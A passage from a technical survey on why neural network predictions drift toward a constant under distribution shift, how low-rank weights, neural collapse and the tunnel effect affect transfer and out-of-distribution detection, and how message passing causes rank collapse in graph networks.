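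The result shows only that the direction of the weights and bias converges. Since b is a single number, its direction is its sign, so the proof shows which class the bias favours but not by how much. The OCS for this loss is ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of positive labels. For p = 0.9 this is about 1.1, but the proof does not show that b stays near this value.

### The theorem on shifted inputs

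Kang and colleagues' main theorem concerns the other half of the explanation, the shrinking signal. It covers two-class ReLU networks with L layers and no biases, and inputs of length at most 1. It assumes that no weight matrix has a singular value above C₀^(1/L), for some constant C₀, and that a shallower and narrower network can classify every training example with a margin of at least 1.

Let f_j(x) be the representation at layer j. For the network that gradient flow approaches, the theorem gives a projection A_j at each layer that keeps only one direction. If shifted inputs have little of their representation along this direction at any one layer, so that ‖A_j f_j(x)‖ is at most ε on average, then the average size of the output is at most about

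C₀ (ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L))

where C₂ is another constant. The first term is small when the alignment is poor, as the explanation requires. For the output to be small, the second term must be small too. But as depth increases, both of its factors approach 1, so the whole bound approaches C₀(ε + 1).

A simpler argument gives a tighter bound for any input, training or shifted. Each layer multiplies the length of its input by at most C₀^(1/L), so after L layers the output's length is at most C₀. In deep networks, the theorem therefore gives no reason to expect smaller outputs on shifted inputs than on training inputs.

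The problem comes from two steps in the proof. Let r be the ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its largest singular value σ₁, so that r² is the stable rank. The part of the matrix outside its leading direction has Frobenius norm σ₁√(r² − 1), which is zero for a rank-1 matrix. The proof replaces this with the looser bound σ₁r. Because r is at least 1 for every matrix, the resulting term can't become small at any depth.

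Keeping the −1 would help if r approached 1 in deep networks, but the proof's limit on r comes from the classification bound of Timor and colleagues, in which r approaches √2 and the stable rank approaches 2. When Kang and colleagues rederive this bound, they absorb the factor √2 into a constant raised to the power 1/L, so it disappears as depth grows. With both steps corrected, the second term approaches √(2 − 1), which is again 1.

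The table shows the size of the second term, without C₀, for the earlier example, where a three-layer network can fit the data with Frobenius norms of at most 10. The last column shows what the corrected argument would give with the regression bound of Timor and colleagues, which holds for non-negative targets.

| Depth | As stated | Corrected, classification | Corrected, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
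| 10 | 1.95 | 2.47 | 1.73 |
| 30 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

A version of the theorem might hold for some regression problems, but only for very deep networks. Like the existing proof, it would have to assume that gradient flow finds the smallest weights that fit the data and that every layer meets a bound that holds only on average.

Kang and colleagues prove a companion result for training data. With enough examples, the average length of a representation at any layer is at least about 1/C₀ when the margin is 1. But C₀ must be at least 1 for the network to reach that margin, so the lower limit for training inputs is no higher than the upper limit for shifted ones. The two results together therefore don't prove that shifted inputs have shorter representations.

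The theorem also assumes that representations of shifted inputs miss the leading direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise this because training never optimises the network for such inputs. The measurements support the hypothesis for rotated digits and noisy photographs, but it can't hold for every kind of shift.

### Shifts that strengthen the signal

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which predictions move away from the OCS. In the first, they altered digits with the fast gradient sign method, which changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the network's predictions for them were farther from the OCS and their representations were larger at every layer. This is probably because the method finds changes that the network responds to strongly, which would tend to line up with its weights.

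The second case arose without an adversary, in networks that predict age from photographs. Their predictions drifted toward the OCS when Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs. Adding impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved the predictions away from the OCS and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. That would explain both results, since blur removes uneven texture and impulse noise adds it.

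In the age networks, the representations at one internal layer shrank with blur and grew with impulse noise. The exceptions therefore fit the proposed mechanism, even though they contradict the general hypothesis. The size of the representations seems to predict drift to a constant better than the OOD score does.

### Inputs that grow without limit

Making an input larger can also reverse the drift. In the rank-1 example, the shifted input had a score of 1.0 and a confidence of 73%. Multiplying its representation by 5 raises the score to 5.0 and the confidence to 99.3%, although the alignment is still 0.2.

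Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this happens in almost every direction. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its class scores are a linear function plus a constant, Vx + a. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one cannot return to it. As we multiply an input x by a growing number α, αx moves along a straight line, so it crosses finitely many regions and stays in the last one.

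From then on, the scores are αVx + a. As α grows, the score of the class with the largest entry in Vx increases relative to the others, and that class's probability approaches 1. The proof requires that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider very likely in a trained network.

Low rank alone doesn't prevent a network from becoming confident as its input grows. If the first layer has rank 1 and responds only to the input direction v, the output is constant along directions exactly perpendicular to v. But almost every direction has some component along v, and a smaller component only means that the input must grow more before the network becomes confident.

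Hein and colleagues measured the average confidence of ordinary image classifiers on test images and on smoothed noise. They also scaled up unsmoothed random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The last column gives the median scaling factor.

| Training data | Confidence on test images | Confidence on noise | Uniform prediction | Factor for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 46.3% | 10% | 1.5 |
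| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.0% | 10% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 82.5% | 10% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 61.4% | 1% | 9.9 |

The two confidence columns partly support Kang and colleagues, since confidence is always lower on noise than on test images. But it stays far above the confidence of a uniform prediction, so these networks are still far from the OCS. The drift also doesn't always increase with distance from the training data. The CIFAR-10 network was 82.5% confident on noise but only 76.4% on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble its training data much more closely.

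The theorem about growing inputs doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range. It doesn't contradict the theorem of Kang and colleagues, which also limits the length of inputs. Networks can still be highly confident on inputs within the valid range. When Hein and colleagues clipped their enlarged noise images back to that range, the networks were more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them. However, they had searched for a scale that gave high confidence, so these images are more like adversarial inputs than ordinary noise.

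Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low-confidence predictions on noise images and slightly altered versions of them. This lowered confidence on noise to that of a uniform prediction over the classes, with little effect on test error, but scaling up the input values enough could still raise confidence to 99.9%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class that dominates the original classes far from the data.

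Smoother activation functions may not help. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that the GELU network they measured diverged in both directions, although a single GELU unit, common in transformers, grows in one direction and flattens to zero in the other.

### Choosing a safer constant

Since the OCS depends on the loss, a designer can choose a loss whose OCS leads to a cautious action. For the reward models described earlier, the OCS assigns −3.5 to every class and 0 to abstaining, so a network that reverts to it abstains.

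Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets by always taking the action with the highest predicted reward. As inputs shifted, the reward models abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never did. The two earned similar rewards on familiar data, but the reward models outperformed the classifier by more as the shift grew. They came fairly close to an oracle, a classifier whose confidence was calibrated on the shifted data.

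However, the comparison favours the reward models because the ordinary classifier doesn't use the penalties. A prediction that is correct with probability p earns p − 4(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. A fairer baseline would abstain whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%, without calibration on the shifted data. If confidence falls under shift, that baseline would also abstain more often. The experiment therefore shows that drift can be useful, but not that predicting rewards is the best way to use it. Neither method would be reliable for shifts that strengthen the signal, such as impulse noise on faces.

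Language models may also have an adjustable default. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that a model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses it learned for unfamiliar examples during fine-tuning. Changing those responses, for instance to "I don't know", can change how the model answers new unfamiliar questions. This default comes from the unfamiliar examples in particular, while the OCS averages over all the training labels.

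### Does low rank cause the drift?

Kang and colleagues found that poor alignment, weak signals and drift tend to occur together. They never varied the rank of the weights while keeping the data and architecture fixed, so their results don't show that low rank causes them. A shift that damages the features a network has learned could weaken the signal even if the weight matrices had many strong directions.

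Weight decay can lower rank, so comparing networks trained with and without it gives some indirect evidence about whether the drift requires low rank. The three networks in which Kang and colleagues measured alignment, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all used weight decay. The networks for furniture pictures, skin images and faces were trained without it and also drifted toward the OCS, so explicit weight decay isn't necessary for the drift. Low rank might still be necessary, because gradient descent can produce low-rank weights without weight decay, and Kang and colleagues don't report the rank of the networks trained without it.

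A more recent experiment does change the leading weight directions. In *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara and Aizawa (2026) average the weights of several saved versions of a ResNet50, then adjust the average along its leading rank-1 components, learning the size of each adjustment from ordinary training data. This made shifted inputs easier to detect from the network's highest class probability, but gave mixed results with a detection method based on distances between representations.

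This is still not a direct test of the low-rank explanation, because the method changes the strength of particular components without systematically varying the rank, and Shinohara and Aizawa measure detection rather than distance from the OCS. The earlier work they build on is also in some tension with the account of Kang and colleagues. They cite RankFeat and RankWeight, two methods whose analyses link overconfidence on shifted inputs to the dominant components of features and weights, whereas Kang and colleagues argue that shifted inputs respond weakly to those components.

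A dominant direction in the weights amplifies the part of an input that lies along it, so an unfamiliar input that aligns with this direction gets a confident prediction, while the prediction for one that doesn't align drifts toward a constant. Low-rank weights would then make confidence depend more strongly on alignment, but they wouldn't determine which shifted inputs are aligned.

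## What unused directions mean for accuracy and for detecting shift

A network that ignores some directions of its representations may miss a feature that would have helped it classify shifted inputs. But if those inputs differ from the training data along the ignored directions, a separate test could use that difference to detect them.

For example, suppose a representation has two entries and the output layer uses only the first. Training inputs have representations near (4, 0), and a shifted input has the representation (4, 3). The output layer gives (4, 0) and (4, 3) the same class scores, but a test for shift could detect the change in the second entry. If an earlier layer had set that entry to zero, neither the classifier nor the test could use it.

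### Shifted data in the nullspace

A model can fail on a new domain, where the same classes appear in a different style or setting. Idnani, Madan and colleagues (*Don't forget the nullspace!*, 2023) trace some of these failures to test data that lie in the nullspace of the features learned from the training domain. They found such failures on rotated digits, wildlife photographs and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and on PACS and DomainNet, two collections that mix photographs with drawings and paintings.

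A simple measure of nullspace occupancy is the share of a representation's squared length that lies in the nullspace. This is 0 for (4, 0) and 9/25, or 36%, for (4, 3). High occupancy doesn't change a layer's output by itself, because W(h + n) = Wh for any n in the nullspace of W. But it can accompany a failure if the used part of the representation has shrunk, as in (1, 3), which is the weak alignment that Kang and colleagues describe, or if the unused part interferes with the used part. For example, if a normalisation step rescales (4, 3) to length 1, the first entry becomes 0.8 instead of the 1 that (4, 0) would give. Trained matrices also rarely have an exact nullspace, so the second entry may still affect the output.

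Idnani and colleagues projected intermediate representations onto the directions that gave the highest training accuracy, and this consistently improved accuracy on new domains. The projection can remove interference, but it can't restore a useful feature the network has lost. It usually lowers the rank of the representations and can't raise it, so the improvement counts against the idea that lower rank always harms accuracy under shift. However, *Quantifying Overfitting* (2023) describes the method as optimising the weights to reduce occupancy, so some of the gain may come from the change in training.

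### The tunnel effect

Transfer to new classes tests how much information a representation retains beyond what its original task needs. Researchers freeze the trained network and train a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its representations of the new classes.

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) attached probes to every layer of image classifiers. In a 19-layer VGG (a plain convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. In a 34-layer ResNet, the tunnel began at layer 20 on CIFAR-10 but only at layer 29 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

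In the tunnels of the plain networks, the rank of the representations fell to about the number of classes, much as in neural collapse. Masarczyk and colleagues measure this rank by counting the singular values of the covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. Because these values are variances, a direction counts if the standard deviation along it is more than about 3% of that along the main direction. In the deeper layers of the VGG, the rank dropped to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps.

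They then trained probes to recognise ten CIFAR-100 classes from the representations of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The probes were usually most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel, and in later layers their accuracy fell along with the rank of the representations. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels and transferred worse, and adding layers to a fully connected network lengthened only the tunnel.

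These results are correlations. A network trained on fewer classes may transfer worse because it learned fewer features. A low count of singular values doesn't prove that a feature is gone, since a probe can amplify a weak feature if it stands out from the noise.

A further experiment shows more directly that the tunnel discards information. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG on five classes and then on a second set of five. They combined the extractor from the end of this training with the tunnel from the end of the first task. A new probe for the first five classes reached 56.1% accuracy after the tunnel but 74.4% when attached directly to the extractor. The extractor was the same in both cases, so the tunnel must have made useful information unavailable to a linear classifier. The experiment still doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the tunnel also changes other properties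 of the representations.

Harun and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, point out that the original study used only small images, included no vision transformers and didn't control for data augmentation. They trained the same 17-layer VGG variant on the same images at two resolutions. At 32 × 32 pixels the tunnel covered layers 9 to 16, but at 224 × 224 it covered only layers 13 to 16. The tunnel's length therefore depends on the inputs as well as on the architecture and the number of classes, and studies of CIFAR-sized images may overstate it.

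Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, study shifts that break spurious correlations. They question whether the last layer is the right place to find features that survive such shifts, and train classifiers on intermediate layers instead. Their question matters for deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer, so it can't recover anything that a tunnel has removed.

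### Predicting transfer from training data

We find a tunnel by comparing the layers of one network. To choose between networks, we would like to predict transfer using only the training classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested many possible predictors on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture, optimiser, learning rate and weight decay but had similar accuracy on the training classes. They then measured how well linear probes on each network learned the classes of CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

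Their best predictors describe the cloud of last-layer representations that belongs to each class. Suppose we project all the clouds onto a random subspace. The critical number of dimensions, N, is the smallest subspace dimension at which a linear boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. The theory they use gives it as

N = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

Here P is the number of clouds, D is their effective dimension and R is their spread relative to their centres. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and approaches 0 when training compresses the clouds far more than is needed to separate them.

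Networks with lower D and Ψ transferred worse. The rank count from the tunnel study also predicted transfer well in most settings, but less consistently. D measures the dimension of each class's cloud, not the rank of the whole representation. Under complete neural collapse with ten classes, each cloud is a single point, so D is 0, but the ten points together span nine dimensions.

The pattern did not hold for images of the original classes with added noise, changed brightness or similar corruptions, where ordinary test accuracy was the strongest predictor. Compression within classes therefore seems to matter mainly when the new task requires distinctions that the old one did not. High dimension alone doesn't ensure good transfer, since untrained networks have very high-dimensional point clouds and transfer poorly.

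Chou and colleagues also applied the two predictors, D and Ψ, to public ImageNet models, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher ImageNet accuracy. For the 14 architectures in their results table, the predictors correctly identified which weights would transfer better in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). That is only 7 more than the 85 that would have been right by always choosing the older weights, which the predictors favoured for 13 of the 14 architectures. On the two largest vision transformers, the predictors were right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

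### How ignored directions can reveal a shift

Detecting shift requires a score that separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A common way to evaluate the score is to set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts. Researchers call this share FPR95, and lower is better.

One simple score is the length of the representation, because shifted inputs often produce shorter ones, as in the drift toward the OCS. Another is the residual, the part of the representation that lies outside the main subspace of the training data. If P projects onto that subspace and μ is the average training representation, the residual score is

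r(h) = ‖(I − P)(h − μ)‖

The two scores can give different results. In this example, the training data lie mostly along the first direction and average near zero. The first entry is also the score of a two-class classifier.

| Input | Representation | Length | Residual | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (4.5, 0.1) | 4.5 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Shifted, weak signal | (1.0, 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 73% |
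| Shifted, extra component | (4.5, 2.0) | 4.9 | 2.0 | 99% |

Length and confidence reveal only the first shift and the residual reveals only the second, which is a reason to combine them. In *ViM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) observe that some unfamiliar inputs are easy to identify from the representation but hard from the class scores, and others the reverse, so their score uses both.

In any classifier with more units in its last hidden layer than classes, some directions in that layer have no effect on the output. With 512 units and ten classes, the output matrix has a nullspace of at least 502 dimensions, even if training did not lower the rank of any weight matrix. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) used the nullspaces of weight matrices to detect unknown classes.

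Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the singular values of the output matrix to split the last-layer representation into a "decisive" part, which strongly affects the class scores, and an "insignificant" part, which hardly affects them. For large shifts, the insignificant part separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than the whole representation did. They compare the features in the insignificant part to those of a random network. These features can still respond to an unusual texture or contrast, because training put little pressure on them to ignore everything except the class.

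The decisive part was more useful for detecting smaller shifts, after a step that reshapes its activations. This makes sense because an unfamiliar animal photographed in an ordinary setting, for example, may differ from the training images mainly in features relevant to the class. Zöngür and colleagues therefore combine the two parts in their final score.

Their split separates out the directions that the classifier's output matrix ignores, whereas the split behind the residual score separates out those along which the training representations barely vary. Training representations can vary a lot along a direction that the classifier ignores, in which case a large value there isn't evidence of a shift. Under complete neural collapse, the two splits coincide because the class means and the output weights point in the same directions.

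Low-rank gradients offer another way to detect shift. If all training images of a class produce similar gradients, the gradients for C classes lie close to a subspace of about C dimensions. *GradPCA* (2025) finds this subspace by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, and uses it to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The method relies on unfamiliar inputs having gradients that can be distinguished from those of familiar inputs, and it works only for classification. It can also need a lot of memory because it stores up to about one gradient vector per class. For all 25 million weights of a ResNet50 and 1,000 classes, that would be 25 billion numbers.

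### Making small deviations count

Residuals can be so small that they barely affect the total distance. Suppose a familiar input is typically at distance 1 from its nearest training examples in the main subspace and at distance 0.05 in the residual directions. A shifted input has the same main distance but a residual distance of 0.15. The total distance rises from 1.001 to 1.011, which is easy to miss. But if the residual distances of familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the shifted input's residual distance is ten standard deviations above their average.

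In *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026) use this fact. They rescale the representations to length 1, split them into main and residual parts with PCA, and compute a nearest-neighbour distance in each part. They then standardise both distances using familiar inputs and take a weighted average.

On a network trained on CIFAR-100, this lowered the share of handwritten digits wrongly accepted from 31.3% with the ordinary nearest-neighbour distance to 2.3%. But the energy score, which is computed from the class scores alone as the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, accepted just 0.01%. Averages over seven unfamiliar datasets are a fairer test. The table gives FPR95 in percent. ReAct is a method that limits unusually large activations.

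| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 38.9 | 58.7 | 70.4 |
| Energy | 23.3 | 50.6 | 64.1 |
| ReAct | 23.5 | 50.5 | 53.6 |
| ViM, from Wang and colleagues | 18.4 | 86.2 | 64.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 30.3 | 36.8 | 57.1 |
| Split distances, from Peng and colleagues | 17.5 | 26.7 | 54.6 |

Splitting the distance helps on average in all three columns, but only slightly on ImageNet, where ReAct does better without using the residual. ViM uses the residual on both CIFAR datasets, but it does well on CIFAR-10 and worse than every other score in the table on CIFAR-100. So a residual score isn't reliably better than one based on class scores.

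Peng and colleagues also state a theorem that detection becomes perfect as neural collapse becomes complete. Let σ be the standard deviation of the distances for familiar inputs, and Δ the gap between the average distances of unfamiliar and familiar inputs. The share of familiar inputs that the test wrongly rejects is at most 4σ²/Δ². This bound approaches zero as training shrinks σ, provided Δ stays fixed. If Δ shrinks in proportion to σ, the bound doesn't improve. The proof also doesn't account for how widely the distances of unfamiliar inputs vary, so it doesn't limit how many of them the test accepts.

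Broader comparisons also find no single best score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) compared many scores on convolutional networks and a vision transformer, grouping unfamiliar datasets by their distance from the training data. Scores based on class probabilities were best at finding mistakes on familiar data. Under stronger shifts, scores based on the geometry of representations did best for convolutional networks. For the transformer, a gradient-based score and one based on PCA reconstruction error stayed competitive. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned representation largely determines how well detection works.

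They also found that keeping only the main PCA directions improved several detectors. This is compatible with the case for residuals because the effect of dropping the other directions depends on what a detector measures. Small components outside the main subspace are mostly noise for a score that compares an input with typical members of each class, but a residual score is computed entirely from them.

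The benchmarks limit how much these comparisons can show. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) inspected the images labeled unfamiliar that its detector accepted most confidently in tests based on ImageNet. Many seemed to contain a familiar class or were ambiguous. The detector combines representations from shallow and deep layers, which makes sense if deep layers discard information. In one comparison, it wrongly accepted 23.7% of unfamiliar inputs, compared with 41.8% for ViM.

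### When a shift leaves no trace

The gap Δ can vanish in practice. *Beyond the Class Subspace* studies classifiers trained on data from a single domain, such as one type of medical image. It finds that training compresses their representations into a low-rank class subspace and suppresses the directions that would show a change of domain. Detection scores based on distances or class scores then lose sensitivity to the shift.

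In the earlier example, if the network maps an image from another domain to (4, 0) instead of (4, 3), no test on that representation can tell it from a familiar image. Keeping the second entry doesn't lower the training loss, because every training image came from the same domain.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) reports the same problem, including for domains close to the training domain. It first filters out inputs from other domains using representations from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on varied images. In one case this reduced wrong acceptances to 0.4%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* also uses DINOv2, but as a teacher during training, so that the classifier keeps some directions it would otherwise lose. Both methods use information from outside the original training data. *Position*, a critique of detectors built on classifiers, argues that there is no simple fix, because a classifier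 trained only on familiar classes can't be expected to identify unfamiliar inputs.

Models sometimes use directions outside the training subspace. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that infer a task from the preceding context. Under some training conditions, their representations of unfamiliar tasks lie nearly perpendicular to the subspace of the training tasks. Removing the relevant perpendicular direction raised the loss on unfamiliar tasks by up to 0.28 nats (units of log probability), while removing random ones had almost no effect. In these transformers, the direction that reveals an unfamiliar task also helps the model perform it.

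### Collapse helps detection and harms transfer

Neural collapse should make detection easier if unfamiliar inputs land away from the tight class clusters. It should also make transfer harder. For example, a probe can't tell dog breeds apart if all dogs have the same representation. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) bases a detector on the hypothesis that collapse also affects the representations of unfamiliar inputs.

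In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun and colleagues (2025) try to get both benefits from one network. They keep the main part of the network (the encoder) relatively uncollapsed and add further layers (the projector) where collapse is stronger. The table gives results for a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with output weights fixed at equal angles. Variability is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so low values mean strong collapse. The last two columns are percentages averaged over eight other datasets.

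| Part of the network | Variability within classes | Error on familiar classes | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 3.79 | 16.4 | 57.4 | 90.6 |
| Projector | 0.09 | 13.6 | 84.4 | 69.5 |

The projector is better for detection and the encoder for transfer, as the argument predicts. But the projector's advantage in detection comes largely from a few datasets. The detection error on CIFAR images was 26% for the projector and 99% for the encoder. It was 99% for both on photographs of aircraft, and the encoder did better on photographs of pets.

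The amount of collapse also doesn't fully determine transfer. In a second network with trainable output weights, the encoder was more collapsed than the one in the table, with a variability of 2.18, yet its transfer error was only 41.9%. Harun and colleagues change how collapsed each part is, so their evidence is more than a correlation. But the encoder and projector differ in depth and in what they compute, and collapse involves both tighter classes and equal spacing between them, so the trade-off is better evidence about collapse than about rank.

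### Experiments that change the number of directions

A few methods deliberately change the dimension of the representations. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, 2023) trains a network with only the most relevant subset of its feature dimensions. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the average FPR95 by 15.96% compared with the best earlier distance-based method. *Pseudo-label Induced Subspace Representation Learning for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) penalises the share of each training vector that lies outside a chosen subspace. It assumes that unfamiliar inputs will mostly fall outside that subspace, an assumption that fails for single-domain classifiers.

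Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025) improve shift detection in *FEVER-OOD* by shrinking the output layer's nullspace, the directions that don't affect the class scores. The energy score depends only on the class scores, so it is the same for (4, 0) and (4, 3) and can't detect any change within the nullspace. Shrinking the nullspace leaves fewer directions in which a shift can be missed. This fits with Ghosal's result, because a distance score works better when familiar data occupy few directions, while an energy score is helped by a smaller nullspace.

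Lowering rank has improved accuracy under distribution shift in some experiments and reduced it in others. *Domain Generalization via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty on the nuclear norm of the features and reports better accuracy on new domains, including wildlife photographs and DomainNet. For one data distribution, it also proves that a network of bounded rank can classify the new domain perfectly, while a network trained with weight decay may do worse than guessing, even with unlimited training data. However, the rank penalty that Park and colleagues applied to coloured digits lowered accuracy on images with mismatched colours.

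Under a limit on rank, a network can keep only some features, and it will tend to keep the ones that reduce the training loss most. Suppose the features are an animal's shape and several backgrounds, and each background predicts the label in only one training domain. The shape helps in every domain, so a network limited to one direction should keep it and drop the backgrounds. In the coloured digits, colour was easier to learn than shape and almost as reliable in training, so the same limit removed the shape. The nuclear norm also depends on the overall size of the features, so the penalty shrinks them as well as lowering their rank. Some of the improvement on new domains could come from the smaller size alone.

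## How message passing lowers rank in graph networks

In an ordinary network, only the weights and the nonlinearity can lower the rank of the representations. A graph network also averages each node's representation with those of its neighbours in each layer, and this can lower rank even if every weight matrix has full rank.

A common design, the graph convolutional network (GCN), has layers of the form

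H′ = φ(WHA)

where H has one column per node, W is the learned weight matrix and A contains the averaging weights. Without φ, the representations after L layers are

W_L ⋯ W₁ H A^L

Each layer multiplies the feature matrix on the left by the weights, which mix features, and on the right by the matrix A, which mixes nodes and is the same at every layer.

### A path of three nodes

Suppose three nodes lie in a row and each one averages its own value with those of its neighbours. (Including the node's own value amounts to adding a self-loop, an edge from the node to itself.) The end nodes average two values and the middle node averages three. Three patterns of values keep their shape under this averaging and change only in size, by factors that are the eigenvalues of the averaging matrix:

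| Pattern | Factor for one layer | Factor for ten layers |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1/2 | 0.00098 |
| (3, −4, 3) | −1/6 | 0.00000002 |

Any starting values are a mixture of these patterns, so after ten layers the ratio of the second pattern to the first has shrunk to about a thousandth of its starting value. If the nodes start at 1, 0 and 0, they all end within 0.0005 of 2/7.

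GCNs usually use a symmetric version of this averaging. Karol (2026) points out in *Exploring Oversmoothing with Householder Matrices* that the two versions have the same eigenvalues but different limits. Plain averaging makes all node representations identical, while the symmetric version makes them parallel, with lengths that depend on each node's number of neighbours. On the path, the middle node's representation ends up about 1.22 times as long as either of the others.

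To see the effect on rank, suppose each node starts with its own feature, so H is the 3 × 3 identity matrix, and every weight matrix is also the identity. With the symmetric version, the singular values of H after L layers are 1, 1/2^L and 1/6^L.

| Layers | Exact rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.45 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.81 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
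| 10 | 3 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The exact rank never changes, because no eigenvalue is zero. The weights have full rank throughout, so the averaging accounts for the entire fall in the other two measures.

How fast message passing lowers rank depends on the graph. On a ring of 100 nodes, the second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.9987, so ten layers leave the slowest-fading patterns at 99% of their relative size. A result about unlimited depth may therefore have little bearing on a ten-layer network on a large, sparsely connected graph.

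### What the weights can change

Roth and Liebig (2023), in *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks*, prove that the same thing happens with learned weights in linear graph networks. For a symmetric A with eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ, the representations after L layers are

Σᵢ λᵢ^L (W_L ⋯ W₁ H vᵢ) vᵢᵀ

The same product of weight matrices multiplies every pattern. Averaged over all feature directions, the weights therefore amplify every pattern equally, and one layer changes the relative size of two patterns by |λᵢ|/|λⱼ|, whatever the weights are. As depth grows, the patterns with the largest |λᵢ| dominate, and these patterns depend only on the aggregation.

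The rank that remains is at most the number of eigenvalues that share the largest absolute value. Averaging on a connected graph with self-loops has only one such eigenvalue. If the graph has two unconnected parts, there are two, so its representations can keep a rank of 2.

The conclusion about actual representations holds only in probability, because particular weights can cancel the effect for particular inputs. Suppose the path has two features, one following the pattern that averaging preserves and the other following the pattern that it halves. If the weights double the second feature at every layer, they cancel the halving and the rank stays at 2 at any depth. But if the second feature also contains a trace of the preserved pattern, a thousandth as strong, the weights double this trace too, and averaging doesn't shrink it. The stable rank then falls to 1.94 after five layers, 1.14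 after ten and 1.00 after twenty.

Roth and Liebig argue that gradient descent would have trouble finding weights that avoid the collapse, and that a slight change in the input would bring it back. That seems right for very deep networks. But at five layers, the weights in this example tolerate the small error well, and training doesn't choose weights at random. So the theorem doesn't show how much trained weights can counteract the collapse at the depths people use.

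Zhang, Higham and colleagues (2025) prove in *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* that the stable rank approaches 1 in linear GCNs with random weights. They extend this to some nonlinear networks, but only if the representations and weights are non-negative, which trained weights generally aren't. In their tests with 300 untrained layers on a ten-node graph, a GCN with tanh activations and large random weights did not collapse by any measure they used.

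### Alike nodes and redundant features

Researchers use three terms for what goes wrong in deep graph networks:

- **Over-smoothing:** the representations of different nodes become alike.
- **Over-correlation:** different features become redundant, because each one is nearly a multiple of the others across the nodes.
- **Rank collapse:** the matrix of node representations approaches low rank.

Over-correlation can occur without over-smoothing. If each node on the path subtracts the neighbourhood average from its own value instead of taking the average, the eigenvalues become 0, 1/2 and 7/6, so the pattern (3, −4, 3) dominates. After ten layers, the next-largest pattern is about 1/4,800 as large. Neighbouring nodes are very different because they have opposite signs, but every feature follows the same pattern, so the representations are nearly rank one.

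Roth and Liebig regard rank collapse as the underlying problem. It leads to over-smoothing when the dominant pattern is smooth, as it is for averaging. A different aggregation prevents over-smoothing, but one or a few patterns still dominate. Roth's dissertation, *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs*, distinguishes two causes. The first is shared component amplification, in which all features within a layer amplify the same patterns. The second is component dominance, in which one pattern outgrows the rest as the layer is repeated.

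### Measuring collapse in trained networks

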